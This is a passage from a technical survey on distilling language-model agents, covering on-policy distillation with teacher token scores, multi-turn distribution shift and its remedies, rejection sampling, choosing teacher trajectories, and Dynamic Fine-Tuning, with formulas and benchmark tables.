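The reverse KL at this token is $0.02 \times 5.30 - 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.086$. The update is tiny when the student copies the letter correctly, but when it drops the letter, the penalty falls on the token where the mistake happened.

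*SAF-OPD* (2026) lists token scores from a response to a mathematics problem. Fourteen of the first fifteen tokens scored between −0.0001 and +0.12, and the other, a colon before a line break, scored −4.95. In another response, some of the largest penalties fell on the words "Consider", "So" and "Conclusion", so part of the signal is probably about style.

Scoring takes little compute because the teacher can read a whole text in one pass, while writing it would take one pass per token. The teacher can also score unfinished attempts, since the score doesn't depend on the outcome. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which most closed models don't provide, and it is simplest to apply when both models split text into the same tokens.

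Thinking Machines judges each token only by its own score. Counting later tokens' scores as well didn't improve results in their experiments. But a tool-using agent depends heavily on what its tools return, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) points out that a token's score depends only on the text before it, not on the tool result that follows. Two searches that the teacher rates as equally sensible get the same score, even if one finds the customer's order and the other finds nothing. The paper therefore adjusts the scores using the evidence each search returns.

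The method dates from 2023. Agarwal and co-authors trained student models on a mixture of text from the students and their teachers, and compared several divergence measures. *MiniLLM*, by Gu and co-authors, used reverse KL on the student's own samples. Thinking Machines also credits DAgger as an inspiration.

### Steps the student never tries

Unlike a written correction, a teacher's score can't show the student a step it would never have taken, because the teacher scores only the steps the student writes.

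The size of the problem is easy to calculate if each step is a single choice. Let $p(a)$ be the student's probability for step $a$ and $w(a)$ its score. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, give the average push on that step's logit (the number that the model turns into a probability) as

$$g(a) = p(a)\,\big(w(a) - \mathbb{E}_{p}[w]\big)$$

Suppose that after an empty search result the refund student almost always invents an order number, and it searches again only once in a million attempts. The teacher would search again 90 percent of the time and invent a number 5 percent of the time. Searching again then scores +13.7, against an average of about −3.0, but the push towards it is only $10^{-6} \times 16.7$, or 0.000017. SFT on the teacher's own step would give a push of about 0.9, roughly 50,000 times as strong.

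He et al. observed this in ALFWorld. They defined a pivotal mistake as an action that lengthens the shortest remaining route to the goal or makes the goal unreachable. The game includes a solver, so they could check for these mistakes. Of 111 failed runs by Qwen3-8B, 72 contained one. Distillation cut the share of tasks that failed from 79 to 56 percent, but the share that failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 percent.

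The training suppressed the original mistakes, whose median probability fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The solver's preferred action became about ten billion times more likely, but its probability stayed below 1 percent at every one of these turns. The student failed about half of the 72 tasks again by making the same kind of mistake. The teacher was a copy of the student with access to extra information, so a stronger outside teacher might have done better.

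To deal with the problem, Thinking Machines first runs SFT to add the teacher's steps to the student's repertoire, then uses distillation to choose among them. Another option is to compute forward KL over all possible next tokens in the student's states, which *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes as one of the method's two main branches. This trains the student towards the teacher's next token even if the student wrote a different one. But the attempt continues from the student's token, so the student still doesn't see the rest of the teacher's step. Teacher corrections supply the whole step, which may be one reason they scored somewhat higher than distillation in direct comparisons.

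Scoring can also miss the consequences of an earlier mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. Similarly, if the refund student invents an order number in its reasoning, copying that number into the `refund` call may get a score near zero, even though that call sends the money.

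### Results on mathematics

The best-known results come from mathematics problems that the models answered without tools. Thinking Machines quotes an experiment from the Qwen3 technical report (2025) and describes its own attempt to reproduce it with an 8-billion-parameter student. Both experiments started from a model already trained with SFT on a teacher's answers. The score is accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

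| Experiment | Further training | AIME 2024, % | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | None | 55.0 | |
| Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3 | On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 GPU-hours |
| Thinking Machines | None | 60 | |
| Thinking Machines | More SFT, to about 2 million prompts | About 70 (extrapolated) | 4.9 × 10²¹ operations (extrapolated) |
| Thinking Machines | On-policy distillation | 70 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations |

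In the Qwen3 experiment, distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, and both compute figures were measured. Thinking Machines' estimate that distillation takes 30 times less compute than SFT is less certain, because its SFT run stopped at 400,000 prompts and the rest was extrapolated from a trend line. The saving falls to about nine times if a dataset of teacher answers already exists and no compute is needed to generate it. The operation count for distillation assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter one, which performed slightly better.

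In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. The student reached its teacher's level with 7 to 10 times fewer updates than the teacher had needed, and an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation, not counting the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines attributes this to the fact that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and copying a known strategy is much easier. The student nearly matched the teacher even when it trained on only one problem, which it attempted 5,120 times.

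SFT may copy just as well in such cases, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Histories that the teacher would not have produced

Teacher scoring is harder on long tool-use tasks because the student's mistakes also change what its tools return. By turn 20 the teacher may be conditioned on a history that it would almost never have produced, and its next-token probabilities may then be a poor guide to what the student should do.

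Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this a two-sided shift. They compare the loss that a developer would ideally minimise, which uses the student's own histories and a perfect guide, with the loss that training actually minimises. If every turn counts equally, the gap between the two is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_S^t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_t}\big[\epsilon_T(s)\big] \Big)$$

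Here $\rho_t$ is the distribution of histories used in training at turn $t$, and $d_S^t$ is the distribution the student reaches by itself. TV is the total variation distance between them, which ranges from 0 to 1. $B$ is the largest possible loss. The last term, $\epsilon_T(s)$, is the error from using the teacher in place of the perfect guide.

Ordinary on-policy distillation makes the first term zero, and training on the teacher's histories keeps the second term small, but neither method controls both terms. The bound doesn't show which term is larger, because measuring $\epsilon_T$ requires a perfect guide.

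#### Conflicting measurements

Several groups measured the divergence between student and teacher to look for signs of the problem. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, using a general 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The KL divergence rose during training while the success rate fell almost to zero. Larger students learned, but they too diverged more from the teacher at later turns.

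*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a small student's call to a Python interpreter fails, the student builds on the resulting error message or wrong value, and the next call fails too. Over 800 trajectories, the gap between student and teacher widened sharply as failed calls accumulated, whereas it grew gradually in reasoning without tools. The teacher's predictions also became less certain and more erratic on the runs with repeated failures.

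In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend, with the divergence per token falling at later turns. In ALFWorld it was mostly lower on failed runs than on successful ones. They think this is because failing agents get stuck in loops. When an agent has issued the same useless command five times, both models can predict the sixth almost perfectly, so their probabilities agree even if the teacher would have acted differently from the start. If the context effectively determines a share $\lambda$ of both models' next-token probability, the measured KL is at most $1-\lambda$ times their disagreement over the rest, or at most a tenth of it when $\lambda = 0.9$.

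Part of the conflict may come from how the groups measured divergence. Wang and colleagues report values of around 1,000 for a trajectory early in training. These look like sums over tokens, which would rise as responses get longer. But Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher's average surprise per token also grew with each turn. Their measure combines the gap between the models with the student's uncertainty, so it too could rise without the gap widening.

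Wang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter student collapsed to 0.3 percent on ALFWorld, but this isn't inevitable. Li, Zheng and colleagues' student of the same size reached 24 percent with a very similar teacher. Zhou and colleagues used a smaller teacher that had been trained on ALFWorld, and a student of the same size reached 83 percent. A teacher's skill at the task seems to matter more than its size.

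#### Whether the teacher is at fault

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the divergence grows because the student can't imitate its teacher or because the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. One result from Zhong and colleagues supports the second explanation. With plain distillation, replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one made the 0.6-billion-parameter student worse. The larger teacher was presumably more capable, but its behaviour was further from the student's.

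Another of their tests suggests that the teacher's scores remain useful after a mistake. Discarding all scores after the first failed tool call gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student an average of 31.9 percent, while keeping them at full weight gave 34.7 percent. Zhao and Yu's takeover experiments also showed that a teacher can often rescue a run that the student has spoiled. This ability doesn't guarantee useful scores for the student's tokens, but it makes it less likely that the teacher's predictions are unreliable after a mistake.

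*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) measures how often the teacher reaches the right answer when it continues from part of a student's attempt, then trains the teacher to do better from such starting points. The trained teacher did so more often than the original, but the paper notes that this success rate doesn't guarantee that the individual token scores are accurate.

### Keeping histories close to the teacher's

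The table shows one result for each of five remedies, in percent. The tasks, teachers and students differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Main change | Test | Plain distillation | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReOPD | The student acts from recorded teacher histories | Maths with Python, 4B student | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Guided-OPD | The teacher takes some turns at first, then none | Average of three agent tasks, 1.7B student | 16.1 | 19.9 |
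| TCOD | Rollouts start short and get longer | ALFWorld, 3B student | 65.7 | 81.4 |
| SOD | Steps with a large gap count less, plus reinforcement learning | Maths, science and code with Python, 1.7B student | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| TurnOPD | Rollouts are shorter and late turns count more | ALFWorld, 1.7B student | 83.0 | 86.3 |

ReOPD, Liao and colleagues' method, replaces the student's own histories with recorded teacher trajectories. It cuts a trajectory at some turn and has the student write the next step, which the teacher scores. No tools run during training. ReOPD samples turn $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$, favouring early turns because the student is less likely to have followed the same path as the recording gets longer.

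When Liao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student to do mathematics with Python, ReOPD beat plain distillation by 1.4 to 2.7 points with all three teachers they tried. The two methods tied on search questions. ReOPD was also at least four times faster per rollout. Liao and colleagues say it helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student, but the gain was smallest with the strongest teacher.

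A better test of the theory varied which model wrote the histories while the same teacher did the scoring. The student learned most from histories written by the teacher's own model, and histories from larger or stronger models made it worse. This fits the idea that a model is best at scoring the kind of text it would write itself.

As with Agentic-DPO, the student never practises after its own mistakes. Favouring early turns also limits the method to short tasks, because on a long one $0.6^t$ gives 92 percent of the training to the first five turns. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) found that this schedule doesn't carry over to tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. Its method instead has the teacher complete runs that the student started, and chooses which turns to replay based on what happened later in the run.

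Guided-OPD, from Li, Zheng and colleagues, uses live rollouts in which the teacher takes some of the turns. The teacher takes every turn at the start of training, and its share then falls smoothly, reaching zero 80 percent of the way through. Training uses reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's, so the student can also learn from steps that it never takes itself.

The next table gives the average success rate on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. The 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 27.7 percent.

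| Student | Plain distillation | TCOD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.3 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| 1.7B | 16.1 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| 4B | 21.1 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The teacher has to withdraw during training. When it instead took a fixed share of turns throughout, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did no better than with plain distillation. It succeeded on 16.1 percent of tasks when the teacher took a quarter of the turns, 15.6 percent when it took half and 14.8 percent when it took three-quarters, though its partial-credit scores rose. Li, Zheng and colleagues think a student with constant help learns to reproduce good intermediate steps but not to recover and finish alone. A permanent teacher share did well in the DAgger-style experiments on programming tasks, but there the teacher also labelled every state.

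In one version of TCOD, the student takes over near the end of a recorded teacher run and finishes the task. As training proceeds, it takes over earlier and earlier. In the refund example, the student would first learn to tell the customer that the money is on its way, then to issue the refund, and finally to search.

### Choosing which turns count

The simpler version of TCOD works forwards from the first turn. The student may take only one turn at first, and the limit rises by one every few updates. Early training therefore covers turns where little has gone wrong yet, and by the time training reaches later turns, the student should make fewer mistakes in the early ones.

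With a teacher trained on ALFWorld, this raised a 3-billion-parameter student from 65.7 to 81.4 percent, and the backward version raised a 7-billion-parameter student from 75.4 to 86.4 percent, slightly above its teacher's 85.7. Both versions cut training time by nearly a third because early rollouts are short. They also prevented the collapse in the 1.7-billion-parameter student, which then reached about 24 percent.

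Wang and colleagues also report that a student can outperform its teacher on tasks the teacher fails. On 121 hard tasks, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 20.7 percent and the teacher solved 6.6 percent. But the researchers had picked those tasks because the teacher failed all ten attempts at each, which lowers the teacher's expected score. Plain distillation, which reached 13.2 percent, is the fairer comparison.

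TCOD's advantage was less clear when Zhou and colleagues ran the forward version on ALFWorld with a different specialised teacher. After 100 updates, it scored lower than plain distillation, with 80.1 against 83.0 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 86.5 against 91.8 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. It was faster, though, and scored higher for the smaller student when both methods had the same training time.

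TurnOPD, Zhou and colleagues' own method, also shortens rollouts, but it sets their length from the data. Periodically, the student runs some tasks to the full limit. TurnOPD then finds the turn by which 80 percent of successful runs have finished, and the average turn at which student and teacher disagree, giving more weight to turns that many runs reach. The larger of the two becomes the next limit.

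TurnOPD also changes how much each turn counts. If every token has equal weight, early turns dominate, because every run has them and the models disagree more there. In ALFWorld the deepest third of turns supplied only about 4 percent of the loss. TurnOPD starts with equal weight per token and moves steadily towards equal weight per turn. Testing the two changes separately showed what each contributes:

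| Version, 1.7B student on ALFWorld | Success, % | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 83.0 | 4.42 |
| Shorter rollouts only | 82.8 | 1.96 |
| New weights only | 85.1 | 2.59 |
| Both | 86.3 | 1.93 |

Shorter rollouts save time, and the new weights improve the student. After the same number of updates, TurnOPD scored 47.2 percent on multi-step search questions and plain distillation scored 47.8 percent, but TurnOPD took a third less time.

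SOD, from Zhong and colleagues, gives less weight to steps where the student and teacher disagree more. Each step's weight is the average gap between them in the first step divided by the average gap in the current one. If the gap averages 0.2 per token in the first step and 0.8 after two failed tool calls, the later step counts a quarter as much. The weight rises again if the gap narrows. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's average rose from 36.3 to 43.0 percent, but SOD also includes reinforcement learning from outcomes. Without that, the average was 40.8 percent, so the weights account for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

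TurnOPD gives late turns more weight, while ReOPD and SOD usually give them less. Either can be right, depending on the setting. A strong specialised teacher still has something to teach at turn 20 of a household task, while a very small student's chain of failed Python calls may leave little to learn from. SOD's rule is risky because a large gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities can also mean that the teacher is right, as it may be when the refund student invents an order number. SOD would then weaken the signal where the student most needs it.

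*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) has the student continue both with and without the teacher's guidance and concentrates training on the guidance that improved what followed, rather than guessing which guidance helps from the size of the gap. This requires extra rollouts.

### Training recovery after a pivotal mistake

He and colleagues found that most pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld are repairable. When they replayed Qwen3-8B's failed runs from the mistake onwards, the model succeeded 8 percent of the time. Replacing the mistake with the solver's action raised this to 59 percent. Leaving the mistake in but forcing the right action on the next two turns raised it to 58 percent.

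PivotOPD therefore brings back some written guidance. After each batch of runs, the teacher reads every run along with its outcome, picks a few turns that may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. It also names the right action for the next one to three turns after the mistake. The student then learns in two ways:

- To avoid the mistake, a frozen copy of the student that can see the better action scores what the student wrote, and training uses reverse KL.
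- To recover from it, the copy writes a response that leads to the recovery action. The student trains on this response without seeing the hint, through forward KL.

Both are combined with reinforcement learning from outcomes. In the refund example, the copy would write the second search after the empty list, giving the student an example to learn from. The software needs a copy of the environment where it can replay the run up to that point.

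He and colleagues also reran TCOD, TurnOPD and SOD with the same teachers and data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7 | 35.3 | 57.0 | 75.0 |
| TCOD | 51.9 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 55.5 |
| TurnOPD | 53.1 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| SOD | 59.5 | 66.1 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| PivotOPD | 73.7 | 93.0 | 76.6 | 81.9 |

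All three of the earlier remedies beat GRPO on ALFWorld and lost to it on WebShop. PivotOPD's lead is smaller against the best of the 13 competing methods, which combined reinforcement learning with a hinted copy of the student and reached 68.2 and 90.8 percent on ALFWorld. The comparison comes from PivotOPD's developers and leaves out ReOPD, Guided-OPD and plain distillation from an outside teacher, so it doesn't show whether the earlier remedies improved on plain distillation on these benchmarks.

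Using reverse KL for the recovery part lowered the smaller student's success rate on ALFWorld from 73.7 to 64.5 percent. Dropping the recovery part and strengthening the other part gave 72.5 percent, so recovery training added little to the final result on ALFWorld, even though it made the student much better at recovering from the mistakes that He and colleagues replayed. Recovery training helped more on WebShop, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

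PivotOPD also helped with real programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised a Nemotron-3.5 student's success rate by 3.2 points, closing about a third of the gap to its teacher, while standard distillation added only 0.2 points.

### Whether the same teacher must do both jobs

Most developers run SFT before distillation, but they disagree about whether the model that wrote the SFT data must also score the student's output. The argument for using the same model for both is that the student picks up its teacher's habits during SFT. A different model would penalise those habits along with real mistakes, so the student would spend part of its training changing style.

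The experiments here show that the model scoring the student's output doesn't have to be the one that wrote its SFT data. Thinking Machines used SFT data written by QwQ-32B and scores from Qwen3-8B, and the student improved by ten points. Liao and colleagues took the initial SFT data for their mathematics agents from an existing collection, and distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher still raised the average from 45.0 to 55.1 percent. Neither experiment tested using the same teacher for both stages, which might have worked better still.

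Using the same teacher for SFT and scoring isn't always enough either. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Lightning OPD, which saves money by scoring a fixed set of rollouts once and reusing the scores. On multi-turn search tasks, the student consistently ended up worse than it had been after SFT, although both stages used the same teacher.

The problem seems to be that the saved scores contain too little information. Lightning OPD stores the teacher's probability only for the token in the recorded text. Sun and colleagues' DistOPD also stores the teacher's and student's probabilities for other likely tokens at selected positions. It performed about as well as live distillation and took roughly as long to train as Lightning OPD. So a shared teacher can't make up for scores that cover too few of the tokens the student might choose.

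### Use in released models

The Qwen3 report is the clearest first-hand account of a laboratory using on-policy distillation for a released family of models. The most recent account is the KuaiRP report of September 2026, on a series of role-playing models. The KuaiRP report says the method avoids distribution shift because the student always trains on its own current output. This explanation addresses the student's side of the two-sided shift but not the teacher's reliability in scoring that output. The teacher's reliability matters less in a conversation without tools.

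*OPD+* (2026) also lists DeepSeek V4 among the models whose training includes the method, though this is a second-hand account. These examples show that laboratories consider on-policy distillation practical at scale, but the evidence on how well it works for long tool-use tasks still comes mainly from research experiments with students of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

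## Mixing and reweighting recorded and self-generated data

Teacher corrections and teacher scoring need a teacher that is available throughout training. A developer who has only old recordings, a student and a way to check results can still choose which trajectories to train on and how much to weight each one. These choices require few resources, but they can't supply a step that is missing from both the recordings and the student's own runs.

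### Training on the student's own successes

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The student attempts each task several times, a check such as unit tests discards the failures, and SFT trains the student on the remaining attempts.

All the information comes from the check. Averaged over trajectories that the student samples itself, the SFT gradient is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one:

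$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = 0$$

If $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, keeping only the successes turns the average into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

which is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The first update is therefore a step of reinforcement learning. After that the student has changed, and the data come from an older version of it.

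Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers to chat prompts, and the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The proposed explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the average, so early updates push the model in random directions and the remaining data no longer match it.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) compared training on unfiltered and filtered trajectories for agent tasks, using GLM-4.6 as its own teacher. The model averaged 0.405 on five benchmarks before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered trajectories and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. Filtering prevented the large drop in performance, but the filtered data improved the original model's average by only 1.6 points.

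Gains can be larger when the student has a fault that it sometimes avoids. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solved only 11.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it formatted commands badly. The model attempted 7,249 programming tasks ten times each, and 6,548 runs passed the tests. They then ran one pass of SFT on those runs, excluding from the loss every turn that had caused a formatting error, so the model trained only on well-formed commands. This raised its score to 20.5 percent.

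The best-known negative result comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). A 32-billion-parameter model solved 15.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite after SFT on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained model then attempted each SWE-Gym task six times, producing 868 successful trajectories. When retrained on both sets together, the base model solved 8.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite, 20 fewer of its 300 problems.

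The same researchers also tried a harness that restricts the agent to a fixed workflow. Two rounds of rejection sampling in this harness raised the share of problems solved from 7.0 to 10.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 19.0 to 19.7 percent, a gain of two problems, for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why successful runs can be poor training data

A student's successful runs come mostly from easy tasks. If it solves one task 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, ten attempts at each give about nine successes on the first and one on the second. A student that fitted these data perfectly would become 1.1 times as likely to produce each successful run on the easy task, and 10 times as likely to produce each one on the hard task. Most of the data therefore come from the task the student has less to learn from. SWE-Gym limited each task to two trajectories,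 which worked slightly better than using every success and made training faster. In the example, this limit would reduce the ratio of easy to hard successes from nine to one to about two to one.

A successful run can also contain bad steps. An agent that runs the same useless command four times before fixing the bug still passes the tests, and SFT trains it on all four commands. The SWE-Gym model that produced the 868 successes got stuck repeating an action in 18.1 percent of its SWE-bench Lite runs, so some of those successes probably contained loops. Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student also got worse when it trained only on its own successful runs.

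Finally, as with DPO on its own runs, the student can't learn a step it never takes. But if the refund agent searches again after one in ten empty results, the filter keeps the runs it needs to learn that step.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues built *LLM4Cov* to find such recoveries. Their agent writes test programs for chip designs, and a simulator scores each draft by how much of the design it exercises. The software takes the worst of several student drafts, has the teacher write several revisions, and keeps the one that raises the score most, if the gain is large enough. In later stages, the student can write the revisions itself. This method selects for repairs rather than easy tasks, but few agents work in an environment that can score every step.

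Repeating the process doesn't always bring further gains. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) ran several self-improvement methods for three rounds on programming tasks. Two peaked in the second round, at 1.8 and 2.4 points above the starting agent on SWE-bench Verified, and then declined. A third, which checks its tasks by running code, gained 4.4 points over three rounds, and *Socratic-SWE*'s own method gained 7.8. These methods also generate new tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejection sampling, but it suggests that reliable checks matter more in later rounds.

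### Choosing teacher data that suit the student

Developers with recordings from several teachers can choose the ones that suit their student. One rule is to prefer trajectories to which the student already assigns high probability, since these should be easy to learn, but a trajectory the student would have generated anyway teaches it nothing.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems. Eleven teachers each wrote three solutions to each of 5,000 problems, and each selection rule picked one of the 33 solutions per problem. The table gives the students' average percentage accuracy on four benchmarks after SFT. The last column gives the results of training on all the solutions from whichever teacher turned out best for that student.

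| Student | Random choice | Most likely for the student | Lowest rank–surprisal ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

Picking the most likely solution helped little and made Qwen3-4B slightly worse than random choice did. The rank–surprisal ratio, which Yang, Lai and colleagues propose, improved on random choice by six to eight points. It looks for text that the student finds plausible but wouldn't usually write:

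$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ of the solution, and $\text{rank}_k$ is the token's rank among the student's possible next tokens, sorted from most to least probable. A token that ranks second with probability 0.1 adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, a ratio of 0.9. A token that ranks first with probability 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, and one that ranks 60th with probability 0.001 has a ratio of 8.7. Lower ratios are better, so both highly predictable tokens and very low-ranked ones count against a solution.

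Simply using the best teacher works about as well, as the last column shows, which makes the gain less impressive. The ratio is useful in practice because it lets developers pick a good teacher from 200 sample solutions, without a training run for each candidate. How well it tracks student accuracy depends on the cap on ranks. Across the 11 teachers, the average correlation was 0.86 with a cap of 100, but 0.70 with a cap of 50. Nobody has yet shown that the ratio works for tool-using agents.

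For agents, the teacher's habits may matter more than its wording. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students on 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers, which had all solved the same tasks in the same harness. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in percent. The third column is the share of a teacher's actions that came after it had inspected the relevant file or directory.

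| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions after a relevant look | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest students, possibly because a strong model can guess what a file contains and edit it correctly without looking, which a smaller model can't copy. DeepSeek's trajectories show the student how to find out what the file contains. They also contain more errors and repairs, but DeepSeek remained the best teacher on 1,700 tasks where none of the trajectories contained an error message.

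Direct tests of this explanation found effects in the same direction, but smaller. Leaving the turns with relevant looks out of the loss lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 20.6 to 17.2 percent, while leaving out the same number of random turns lowered it to 19.1. The gap of about two points between 17.2 and 19.1 is roughly the size of the variation between runs that Peng and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

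A pass-or-fail filter can discard useful training data. The larger student scored 16.1 percent after training on only 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful ones from Claude. The smaller student scored 3.5 percent with the failed trajectories, so it may need examples of completed tasks.

#### Restating the teacher's data

A student can also rewrite a teacher's solution in its own words before training on it. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to do the rewriting, checks that each rewrite still does the task, and uses the original if it doesn't. This caused less forgetting than plain SFT or rewriting with a fixed prompt. The paper also cites a lower training loss as evidence, but this is weaker because text close to the student's own has a low loss before the student has learned anything.

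*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model to show a particular trait, such as concern for animal welfare, on examples in the teacher's words or on the same content rewritten in the student's words. The student's wording preserved more accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the teacher's wording instilled the trait more strongly.

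Tool calls can be rewritten less freely than prose. The refund student can rephrase its reasoning before a search, but it must keep the email address unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that even perfectly chosen or rewritten recordings leave the student unprepared for the histories its own actions produce.

### SFT as reinforcement learning with a strange reward

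Instead of changing the data, a developer can change how much each token counts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the student's own responses. For a task $x$ with recorded response $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

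where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the student's response matches the recording and 0 otherwise. Only the matching response contributes to the average. The student writes it with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the left side.

The right side has the form of a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for matching the recorded response. The less likely the student is to write that response, the larger the reward. Wu and colleagues argue that this inverse-probability weight makes training unstable and leads the student to memorise unusual text.

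Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the student's probability for that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \text{sg}(p_j)\,\log p_j\Big]$$

Here $p_j$ is the student's probability for the $j$-th recorded token, and $\text{sg}$ means training treats the factor as a constant. Since $p_j \nabla_\theta \log p_j = \nabla_\theta p_j$, DFT raises the sum of the token probabilities, while SFT raises the sum of their logarithms.

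The gradient that raises the recorded token's logit has size $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token.

| Student's probability for the recorded token | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |

The SFT push never exceeds 1, so the inverse-probability weight is less extreme than it looks in the formula. DFT largely ignores tokens to which the student assigns low probability. This helps when those tokens are matters of style, but hurts when they are the behaviour being taught, such as a second search that the refund student would make once in a million attempts. On-policy distillation has the same weakness.

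The results fit this reading. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. On factual questions, where the student has to learn something new, accuracy was 31.2 percent before training, 36.6 after SFT and 30.1 after DFT.

The mathematics scores may overstate DFT's benefit. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so the model drew tokens according to its unadjusted probabilities. DFT makes already likely tokens likelier, so the model makes fewer random errors under this kind of sampling. The comparison would be fairer if each model were sampled at its best temperature.

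DFT also worked well on the student's own correct answers. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on these answers raised its average from 15.9 to 24.0 percent with SFT and to 35.4 percent with DFT, above the 32.0 percent that GRPO reached. Wu and colleagues didn't test DFT on agents, but Chen and Yuille did, using it as a baseline on customer-service tasks, where it beat SFT by 7 to 11 points.

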